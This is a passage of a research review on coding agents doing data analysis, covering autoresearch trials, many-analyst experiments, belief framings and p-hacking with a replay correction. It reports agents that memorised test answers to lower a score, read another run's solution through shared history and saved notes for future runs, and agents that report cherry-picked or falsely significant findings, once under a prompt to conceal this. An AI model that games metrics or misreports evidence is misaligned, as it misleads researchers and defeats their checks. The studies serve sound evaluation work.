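### Agents that maximise a score

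A researcher reviewed the changes made by Chen and colleagues' agents. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) let agents work without a reviewer in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. Their app checks how well people have memorised the Quran. It has to use an error-prone automatic transcript to identify which verses a person recited, and then split the transcript by verse. Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts to write software for this. They could edit only their own solution, and they kept a change only if it reduced the error on a fixed measure. Each attempt lasted up to an hour or 30 experiments.

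The score was the sum of three kinds of error: wrong verses, wrong splits and failures to reject recordings that were not recitations. Lower scores were better, and a program that did nothing scored 2. In the first study, the agents could see all 258 recordings used for scoring, and the error reports included the correct answer after each miss.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: error on visible recordings | 0.062–0.088 | 0.005–0.010 |
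| First study: verse numbers written into the code | 0 | 19–41 |
| Second study: error on visible recordings | 0.044–0.098 | 0.008–0.045 |
| Second study: average verse and split error on held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.085 |

In the first study, Codex's final scores were about ten times better than Claude Code's, largely because Codex had memorised answers. One of its programs contained a garbled transcript paired with the correct verse. The instructions did not prohibit memorising, but Claude Code stopped earlier and refused to add special cases for single recordings. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe Claude Code as behaving like a "generalizer" and Codex like a "metric-maximizer", but they warn that three attempts by each agent are too few to establish a lasting trait.

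For the second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings, told the agents about the held-out set, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated each attempt. The memorised verse numbers disappeared. The researchers made all four changes together, so the study can't show which change was responsible.

The ranking was also not what they expected. Codex identified and split verses better than Claude Code on the held-out recordings, but its full score was worse (0.251 against 0.121, where lower is better) because one of its programs accepted a recording that was not a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so that one mistake added 0.5 to the program's score. An agent's willingness to exploit a bad test is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on a good test.

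The best agent-written program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, against 0.760 for the pipeline that people had built by hand over several months. The paper reports this as a roughly tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old pipeline's score came from a single failure to reject a recording. On verses and splits alone, the old pipeline scored about 0.26, which makes the improvement roughly threefold. The researchers also chose the winning program by its held-out score, which slightly overstates its performance, and the old pipeline's builders had not optimized for this metric. Even so, the agent's program was good enough to replace the old one in the app.

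Hiding test data from an agent takes some care. Before the researchers isolated the attempts, one Codex run used the project's shared version history to read another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs". If an annotation project leaves its held-out labels in a neighbouring folder, an agent could easily read them too, which would invalidate the test. However, both agents independently reported that one reference label was probably wrong, and people later confirmed that it was.

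### What the successful trials had in common

| Trial | What the system could change | Reference labels | Held-out test | Person reviewing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Wording and rules in the prompt | Yes | Yes, but no final set left untouched | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Rules in the codebook | Yes, for scoring; experts also settled hard cases | Yes | Experts guided them |
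| Ghosh and colleagues | How much each model's label counts | For scoring only | Not applicable | No |
| Doropoulos and colleagues | How the team reached its answers | For scoring only | Not applicable | No |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues | The solution's code | Yes | Yes, in the second study | No |

In all five trials, people had chosen the categories and had reference labels to check the results against. In the two trials where agents repeatedly adjusted their work to match reference labels, held-out data showed how much of the apparent success was real.

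Human review was less common, and Askarbekuly and colleagues succeeded without it. Their task suits agents working without review because the text of the Quran is fixed and a person either recited a verse or did not. Labels such as "engaged" and "hostile" depend on how they are defined, and a held-out test cannot replace human review of them because the held-out labels come from the same annotators and reflect the same shortcuts.

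Meeting these conditions also leaves the agent with less to decide. Once a researcher has chosen the categories, written a codebook, had people label several hundred newspaper articles and set some of them aside, they have already made most of the decisions that an agent would make if told only to "measure the stance of these articles".

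## Repeated-run experiments: the same question given to many agents

When Lee and colleagues repeated a request, Claude Code built three different pipelines. Other researchers have designed whole experiments around such repetition. They give the same dataset and question to many runs that cannot see each other's work, then compare the methods, estimates and written conclusions. These can vary separately, so two runs may reach the same estimate by different methods, or describe the same estimate differently.

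Social scientists first ran this kind of experiment with people. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

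### Identical instructions, different answers

The experiment closest to labelling is in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, where Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to write code that analysed twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. One step was to decide which appointments were reappointments, which amounts to giving every record a yes-or-no label. Cui and Alexander told the models to match names, positions and organisations, but not how to sort the records or handle missing values.

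Cui and Alexander made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompting style and temperature. Small choices about sorting and missing values changed which records counted as reappointments. Where the resulting rates differed from a human analyst's, they were nearly always lower. In a later step, the agents estimated whether reappointment rates rose or fell with the number of appointments, and their estimates differed in both sign and size. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but a few would have supported claiming one. Results sometimes varied between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero.

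These models wrote their code without seeing what it produced, so they were not agents in the sense used here. Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They ran Claude Code 150 times, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6. Each run tested six hypotheses about how trading in a large US stock fund changed between 2015 and 2024. The design follows a study by Menkveld and colleagues, in which 164 teams of finance researchers did a combined total of about 27 years of work. The agents took 25 hours and cost $1,558.

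The table covers four of the six hypotheses. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates, in percentage points a year.

| What the agents measured | Most influential choice | Interquartile range, all agents | Range among agents who made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Count dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | Use logarithms or raw values | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
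| Volatility | Use logarithms or raw values | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Market efficiency | Which statistic, and whether to ignore its sign | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |

For trading volume, almost all of the disagreement came from whether agents counted dollars or shares. Agents that counted dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both were right, because the fund's price rose over the decade. Agents that used the same measure got nearly the same number. For market efficiency, agents that made the same main choice still differed about as much as the whole group.

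The spread also depends on how many agents pick each option. Here, 40% counted shares, so the lower edge of the middle half fell among the share-counters and the upper edge among the dollar-counters. The range was therefore the distance between the two groups (6.1 + 4.6 = 10.7). If only 20% had counted shares, both edges would have fallen among the dollar-counters and the range would have been close to zero, even though the agents would still have given the same two contradictory answers.

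Gao and Xiao then tested whether review would bring the agents' results closer together. In the second stage, each agent revised its work after written comments from an AI reviewer. About 42% changed a measure, but the spread of results hardly changed, because the agents generally did not move towards the middle. In the third stage, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same family of measures, the spread then fell by 80–99%. Yet 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao reasonably call this imitation. Models also converged after reading each other's answers in the discussions that Parfenova and colleagues simulated.

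### Changing the model or the framing

The runs so far differed in model and settings, but nobody told them what to find. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, did. They used the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys, and fixed the exact quantity to estimate in each. Four models worked under five framings:

- Neutral.
- Sceptical: the agent suspects that the hypothesis is false.
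- Enthusiastic: the agent is already convinced that it is true.
- Confirmation-seeking: the agent should search for the strongest defensible support.
- Strongly confirmation-seeking: the agent must maximise the evidence in favour, however it manages to, and keep quiet about this in its report.

The runs differed in their control variables, type of regression and treatment of uncertainty. The election data were used to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology, and the estimates ranged from negative to positive. Verdicts varied most with the framing. The share of runs in which the agent judged the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest framing than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The difference was modest between the sceptical and enthusiastic framings, which only state a belief.

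An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript and rejected a third of the 4,946 runs, including 57% of those under the strongest framing and 21–23% of those under the neutral and belief-only framings. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between framings but did not eliminate them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and the auditor rejected its own model's runs least often (18%, against 48% for Qwen3 Coder). Those runs may have been better, or the auditor may have judged them more leniently.

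### Do agents make research more uniform?

Too little variation between runs is a worry, as well as too much. If thousands of researchers rely on a few models, they may all end up analysing data in the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) shows that different language models give similar answers, even to open-ended questions.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in data analysis in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a separate study from the reproduction tests described earlier, which Alizadeh also led. They gave Breznau and colleagues' question and data to Claude Code, with Opus 4.7, and Codex, with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent 20 times and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. Most teams tried several, as did the agents in most runs.

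| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: average number of specifications | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Method: typical similarity of two specifications (1 = identical) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Estimate: share showing no significant effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Conclusion: hypothesis supported | 8 of 72 teams | 2 of 20 runs | 3 of 20 runs |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of human teams and Claude Code exceeded it, which is true when diversity is measured by the number of specifications. When it is measured by similarity, Claude Code's specifications were about as varied as the human ones, and Codex's were much more alike. Human teams also made 32 choices that neither agent ever made, including adding six Eastern European countries to the sample.

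All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which 58% of the human teams had done. The instructions asked for an average yearly change, which may have led the agents to use a trend line. The choice of method also differed between models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of statistics and every Opus agent used another.

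The evidence for uniformity is mixed. These agents used more than one analysis, but each model favoured certain options, and the agents never chose some options that people often choose.

### Why two experiments on belief disagree

Alizadeh and colleagues also used Breznau and colleagues' data to examine whether an analyst's politics affect the answer. Human teams opposed to immigration reported an average effect of −0.013 standard deviations, against −0.001 for neutral teams. The researchers then told the agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents' average effect moved slightly in the opposite direction, from −0.008 to −0.007.

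The belief seemed to change the agents' methods. Claude Code added countries, and Codex added complexity to its statistical models, but no single choice changed by a statistically detectable amount. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, differences that could easily be due to chance.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents opposing beliefs about four questions: immigration and welfare support, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Twenty agents held each belief. On all four questions, the agents' headline estimates leaned towards their assigned belief. On immigration, the gap between the two camps was 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao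 and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship.

An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and the gaps above come only from those 137. In a sample of 40 reports, most of the human reviewers agreed that 31 were sound, though they often disagreed with each other.

The two experiments used much the same immigration data, but gave the agents very different jobs:

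| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One sentence, compared with no stated belief | A paragraph, compared with the opposite belief |
| Reminders | None | "Recall your perspective" in every round |
| Earlier evidence | A previous study found no general effect | The evidence generally favours the agent's own view |
| Order of work | Write a plan before running anything, then carry it out | Ten rounds of ten specifications, each planned after seeing earlier results |
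| Choosing results | "Do not tune results" | Pick one of 100 results as the headline |
| What the researchers compared | Average of all the estimates in a run | The headline estimate |

The order in which agents plan analyses and see results, and their choice of a headline result, probably matter most. In the first of Miao and colleagues' ten rounds, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap grew as they saw results and decided what to try next, and again when they picked a headline result. For example, according to their notes, two agents got nearly identical negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to other differences between countries and adjusted for those differences. An agent that has to commit to a plan before seeing any estimate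 has less opportunity to react selectively. Averaging over every specification can hide a one-sided choice of headline result.

That explanation is incomplete, because Bertran and colleagues' agents could also look at results and revise, yet a belief alone moved their verdicts only modestly. The reminders, the ten compulsory rounds or the instruction to "trust your own judgment" about which findings are credible may have strengthened the effect. Comparing two opposing beliefs also gives a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. Miao and colleagues found that the gap persisted with Codex and when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, which ruled out two other explanations. The missing experiment is to give the same opposing beliefs to agents that must follow a plan written in advance.

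The effect was much clearer when Alizadeh and colleagues directly told another set of agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex's count rose from 3 to 5. But the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be chance, so anyone who checked only its full list of estimates would have missed the change in its conclusions.

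Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules, because fewer of its plans stated in advance what would count as support. Their counts fit this explanation only partly. Of the 20 runs told which answer to favour, 12 had no rule and 18 declared support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule declared support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule seems to offer little protection when the agent writes it after being told which answer to favour.

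### A sign of unreliability or a map of the choices?

One way to read this variation is that a single run can't be trusted. Someone who asked one of Gao and Xiao's agents about trading volume would have had about a 40% chance of getting a report on share volume, which fell. That report would have looked as competent as one on dollar volume, and the reader might never have learned that dollar volume rose.

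On the other reading, the variation is useful because it shows how much a result depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Scholars have had a similar argument about human teams. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that Breznau and colleagues had tested several hypotheses at once, since teams could choose between different measures of immigration and six areas of policy. A person might support public pensions and oppose public housing, so different answers need not conflict. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had deliberately copied a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

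The agents were given only the word "volume", so measuring trading volume in dollars and measuring it in shares are both right, though they answer separate questions. Variation between runs is a fault in a report that hides it, but a researcher who sees all the runs and what caused them to differ can learn from it.

Gao and Xiao went on to build a system that produces such a map using four agents. One lists the possible choices in a published study, another rejects the indefensible ones, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten management papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. In one paper, all 216 specifications gave a result in the published direction, but only 30% were statistically significant. In another, the published conclusion held in 58% of specifications that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that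 used an alternative definition.

These percentages depend on which options the agents think of and how many versions of each they include, so they are not probabilities that a finding is true. The map may also change if the agents repeat the process. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a similar project on finance papers, analysed each paper once, with one agent rating the choices. It acknowledges that other agents might have produced a different list.

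Repeated runs sometimes show that the agents' choices hardly affect the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever the team had not specified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. In physics, *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an agent's research plans varied in their algorithms, but 35 repeated analyses of each of two experiments agreed well on the main physical quantities. Quantities such as wavelength leave much less room for interpretation than support for social policy does.

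### What agreement between runs establishes

If 20 runs of one agent all choose the same method, the next run will probably choose it too. But the agent could still choose a different method as often as 14% of the time, because at that rate 20 runs in a row would match about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Agreement between runs measures how consistent the agent is under one set of instructions, not whether the method is right or whether other methods would give the same answer.

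In Gao and Xiao's check with a second company's models, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares. A researcher who used only Codex would have seen near-perfect agreement that volume was falling, and would have had little reason to suspect that most Claude agents found it rising. Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, but these models can still make the same choices, just as they made the same errors in Kohli's tests. Agreement between runs that used different methods is more reassuring still, because it shows that the result holds across at least those methods.

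### From choosing variables to choosing labels

Most of these agents started with data that somebody had already measured. The survey answers and share prices were in the files, and the agents chose which columns to use and which statistical model to fit. An agent told to "measure the stance of these articles" has to create the column first. Some of the findings probably carry over to that job:

- A vague concept invites different measures, and the measure can reverse the result. "Hostile" is at least as vague as "volume". One run might count articles that quote only critics of immigration, another might count only articles in which the journalist takes a side, and they could disagree about which newspaper is more hostile. Cui and Alexander's reappointments show that even a fairly explicit labelling rule leaves gaps for a model to fill.
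- Repeated runs of one model can miss options that another model, or a person, would choose.
- An agent can describe the same numbers differently when someone asks for a particular answer. This step comes after the labelling, so it should work in much the same way however the labels came about.

These experiments did not test how often agents would choose a keyword list, a trained classifier or an LLM prompt, or whether an assigned belief would affect a codebook or the labels of borderline articles. Their figures for disagreement also do not apply to labelling. Labelling could produce more disagreement, because every method adds its own errors and, as Baumann and colleagues showed, the choice of model and prompt alone can change a finding.

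Labelling has one advantage for this kind of research, which is that two sets of labels can be compared article by article, with each other and with labels from people. When two regressions disagree, there may be no way to tell which is better. A researcher could start 20 runs of each of two agents on the newspaper articles, tell half of them that one newspaper is biased, and record each run's codebook before it labels anything. The researcher could then compare the codebooks to see whether the belief had changed the definition of hostility, and the labels to see whether it had changed how the agents applied that definition.

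## Experiments on selective reporting: agents that look at results before choosing

The agents that Miao and colleagues tested drifted towards their assigned beliefs as they saw results. Choosing an analysis after looking at results makes p-values too small even when nobody assigns a belief. In November 2026, the economists Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich measured this problem and proposed a correction in *Inference after coding agents*.

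### Why a valid test stops being valid

In their example, a researcher asks an agent whether a higher minimum wage affected employment, and the agent can study either teenagers or adults. The test for each group is sound, so if the wage increase had no effect, each test would give a p-value of 0.05 or less in 5% of datasets. An agent that always reports on teenagers keeps this 5% false-positive rate. If the agent instead looks at both groups and reports the smaller p-value, it will find a "significant" effect in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of datasets, assuming the two p-values are independent.

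The agent can produce a misleading result without intending to. It might notice a drop among teenagers, reason that many teenagers earn the minimum wage, and focus on them. If the drop had appeared among adults, it might have found an equally good reason to focus on adults. The p-value will therefore be too small, even if the agent runs its test correctly and describes it accurately.

### A job programme that did nothing

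Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an invented employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and data on nine outcomes, such as earnings and distress, at both 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. A codebook set the statistical method, but the agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date and the group of participants.

The prompt said the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". It also told the agent to explore the data as it saw fit, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

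| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Share of those whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Both, as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 19% |

All of these significant findings were false. But in more than half of their reports of significant findings, the two Claude models wrote in the opening that the finding had failed, for example under a stricter test. A person who read those reports would probably not be misled, but software that collected only the p-values would still count the findings as significant.

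The tests themselves worked properly. When the researchers took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for a companion experiment and ran them on new data with no effects, only 4–6% of the results were significant. The false findings came from searching through many comparisons. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 comparisons, and if these were unrelated, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time. The agents ran many more tests than that, with a median of 90 for GPT-6-Luna and 378 for Claude Opus 5.5, by their own count. GPT-6-Luna did no better when the researchers took data from three published studies and replaced the real treatment with a meaningless one, reporting a significant effect in 97% of those datasets.

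An agent asked for one compelling finding has little room to answer that there isn't one. Many people would also hand over their best-looking result if a manager asked for it in those words. The 54–98% range therefore applies to agents given that request and doesn't measure how often agents report false findings in general.

### What happens under other instructions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave each agent 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agent had to judge whether its own model would forecast later returns better than the historical average, and it could answer "no". Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to answer "yes" only if it would reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification it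 had tried.

| Agent | False "yes", neutral instructions | False "yes", with the added rule | Real signal found, neutral instructions | Real signal found, with the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A conventional test that adjusted for the number of predictors gave a false "yes" in 8% of the samples and found the real signal in 56%. The extra sentence made the agents stricter than that test, and the two GPT models then missed most of the real signals. Hints about earlier research also changed the answers. Across a mix of samples with and without a signal, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "yes" 61% of the time when told that earlier research had found a signal, and 32% when told that success was very unlikely.

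GPT-6.1-Sol's rate of false findings ranged from 88% in the job-programme trials to 20% or less in Liu's task. The tasks differ too much to attribute that whole gap to the wording. The effect of the added sentence is much better evidence that wording matters, because the rest of the instructions stayed the same.

A neutral question does not remove the problem entirely. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked Codex yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets, then repeated the questions after shuffling every column to destroy any relationships between them. They saw agents read too much into insignificant estimates and rely on whichever test looked most favourable. For one dataset, Codex leaned towards "yes" on the real data, but its answers overlapped too much with its answers on the shuffled data to be trusted.

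It also matters whether agents choose an analysis before or after seeing the data. In an experiment in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven LLMs spent ten rounds looking for a way to adjust the results of trials with no effect. When they could see the complete data and each p-value, 9.6–12.5% of their final results were falsely significant. When they had to fix each analysis before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4–7.9%. Picking the most significant of these same analyses on the complete data raised the rate to 8.8–12.1%, so the lower rate was not due to better analyses.

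### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

A researcher can restart an agent with no memory of its first run and have it choose again, which is impossible with a person who has already seen the results. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice depended on the results.

Let u be the p-value the agent reported. The corrected p-value answers this question: if there were no effect, how often would the chosen analysis give a p-value of u or less, counting only the datasets on which the agent chooses it? By Bayes' rule:

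Pr(p ≤ u | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen)

If there is no effect, a valid p-value is u or less with probability u, so:

corrected p = u × λ, where λ = Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is how often the agent chooses an analysis when its result is at least as favourable as the one observed, divided by how often the agent chooses that analysis overall. If the results do not influence the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. In the minimum-wage example, the agent chooses the analysis of teenagers half of the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when its p-value is 0.05 or less. So λ = 0.975 / 0.5 = 1.95, and the corrected p-value is 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975, which matches the 9.75% above.

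Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and λ is 2.42. The corrected value is 0.03 × 2.42 ≈ 0.073, which is no longer significant at 0.05. Because λ depends on the p-value as well as on the agent and the analysis, a researcher has to estimate it afresh each time:

1. Save the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved program on each. Separate the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is u or less, from the rest.
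3. Restart the agent with the original prompt on some subsamples of each kind. Record how often it chooses the same statistical model and null hypothesis, including the same population and outcome.
4. Calculate the overall rate as u × (rate on favourable subsamples) + (1 − u) × (rate on the rest). Divide the rate on favourable subsamples by this figure to get λ.

In the job-programme trials, a test based on this correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. Some of this reduction came from 19 of 99 trials in which no replay chose the original analysis, because the method treats such findings as not significant by default.

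The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test was significant in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. When the increase was 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

### What agents said and what they did

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to the immigration data that Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams. The request came from a fictional group that favoured more open immigration and wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six questions about the welfare state and chose the one about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Yet it logged the additional regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

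The replays contradicted the log. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). Weighting these rates by the reported p-value of 0.0123 gives an overall rate of 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% ≈ 6.5%, and a λ of 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030, so the finding remained significant. The finding also went against the group's position, which suggests that the agent was selecting for clear results rather than results the group would welcome.

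Newer models may be harder to influence through assigned beliefs. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between agents assigned opposing beliefs reappeared. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief. This may help explain why Alizadeh and colleagues, who used newer models than Miao and colleagues, found so little effect.

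The second application used Card and Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, taken in 1992 before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The agent was prompted to give the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify.

| Agent | Same analysis chosen, favourable subsamples | Same analysis chosen, other subsamples | λ | Reported p | Corrected p |
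|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one specification whether or not it looked favourable. In 97% of its replays it openly declined to lead with the most compelling result, and in one run it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It named Card and Krueger in about a fifth of its sessions, so it might have been following a study it remembered, but λ was still 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. The same model had reported false findings in 74% of the job-programme trials, so it may not show the same restraint in other tasks.

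In the restaurant study, GPT-6-Luna also chose how to measure employment, for instance by counting all staff or converting part-time jobs into full-time equivalents. It chose each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the lowest p-value. A stronger model reviewed its analyses and passed 98.5% of them, so checking each analysis for errors would not have revealed the selection.

### Why the agents' own corrections fell short

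Many agents tried to correct their p-values for the searching they had done. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and the related Holm correction does the same to the smallest p-value. In the restaurant study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053.

That count of 26 is not a sound basis for a correction, because the list of tests must be fixed before anyone sees the data and must include those the agent would have reported if the data had looked different. On subsamples, GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194. The corrected value would have been 0.16 with 6 tests and 1 with 194. Across its replays, the model chose 129 different analyses, so 26 was too few for a valid correction, although it was already enough to eliminate the finding.

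The agents also rarely reported corrected p-values prominently. In the job-programme trials, all four gave the uncorrected p-value for their main finding, and only 7–25% of the significant reports mentioned a corrected one in the opening. Agents also applied corrections inconsistently. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis in 49 trials with a real effect, but corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and for none in the other nine. Its approach kept 30 of the 49 true findings, whereas a correction based on how the analysis was chosen kept 39.

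Liu's results suggest that much of the failure was in the reporting. When he added a sentence that made the agent's answer depend on its own correction, false findings almost disappeared. That is useful protection from a single sentence, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate and can hide most real effects.

### Assumptions and cost

The replay correction depends on several assumptions:

- Stable selection. The agent's preference for favourable results must be about the same on a subsample as on the full data, although a subsample may have 200 people instead of 2,000.
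- Repeatable choices. The agent must choose the same analysis reasonably often. A request to "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis every time.
- Accurate reporting. The program must do what the agent says it does, and the agent must describe its analysis correctly. Invented results like those Lee and colleagues found would break this assumption.
- A fixed prompt. The researcher must write the prompt before seeing the data. If the researcher reads the first report and asks the agent to try only the longer articles, a person has made a selection that replaying the agent cannot reproduce.
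- Independent units. The people, restaurants or countries in the data must be independent of one another. The method does not yet cover time series.

The test must also be one that would have been valid if someone had chosen it in advance.

Replays make up most of the cost. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 to 640 replays for each job-programme trial, 1,000 for the immigration study and about 3,000 per agent for the restaurant study. An analysis by one of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that rate, 1,000 replays would cost about $1,700, which is little compared with the cost of a large survey but 1,000 times the cost of the run being checked. They would take 250 hours of agent time, though many could run at once.

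### An agent that tries three codebooks

Suppose an agent writes three codebooks for "hostile to immigration", labels the 2,000 articles with each, and keeps the one that shows the clearest gap between the newspapers. If the newspapers do not differ and the three p-values are independent, a reported p-value of 0.03 should be 1 − 0.97³ = 0.087. Codebooks for the same concept overlap, so the correct value would probably be somewhat lower.

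In principle, the replay method covers this. Gunsilius and colleagues count the construction of the outcome as part of the analysis, so a different codebook means a different analysis. A researcher could restart the agent on subsamples of the articles and see whether it chose the same codebook more often when that codebook showed a clear gap. But Gunsilius and colleagues did not test this, because all their agents worked with data that somebody had already measured.

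The method would be hard to use in practice if the agent wrote its own codebooks. Two replays would rarely produce the same definitions, and a small change in wording can change many labels, so there might be no matches from which to estimate λ. The method is much more likely to work if the researcher supplies three codebooks and lets the agent choose. News articles also violate the independence assumption when several cover the same event.

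A shuffling test like the one Rewolinski and colleagues used does not require matching codebooks. The researcher removes the newspapers' names from the text, assigns the articles to the two newspapers at random and runs the whole agent again, many times. If the agent reports a p-value of 0.03 or less in 15 of 100 such runs, a reported 0.03 on the real data is weak evidence of a difference. The test requires many runs, and articles about the same event would need to be shuffled together.

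Neither method corrects the labels. If a codebook produces uneven errors, as in the earlier example of two equally hostile newspapers, the false gap will appear in nearly every subsample. An agent that always chose this codebook would have a λ of 1, and the misleading p-value would remain unchanged.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the analysis, cannot protect studies that use LLM labels. One reason is that labelling takes so little effort that a researcher can try twenty prompts in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. The remedy given in the title is to register a plan for the next LLM, which nobody has been able to try yet.

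Preventing the selection is easier than correcting for it. The researcher can withhold the newspapers' names until the agent has fixed its codebook, so the agent cannot see the gap between them while it chooses. Another option is to develop the codebook on some of the articles and compare the newspapers on the rest. Liu tried something similar by applying a fixed test to months of returns that the agents had not seen. False findings stayed at or below 5%, but the test detected only 25–28% of the weak signals, so a researcher with few articles may prefer to hide the names.

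## Usage records and surveys: how much supervision agents receive

Held-out labels, hidden newspaper names and corrected p-values help only if a person sets them up and acts on the results. Evidence on how closely people supervise agents comes mostly from software companies' usage records and from surveys, and nearly all of it concerns programming.

### How long agents run before anyone steps in

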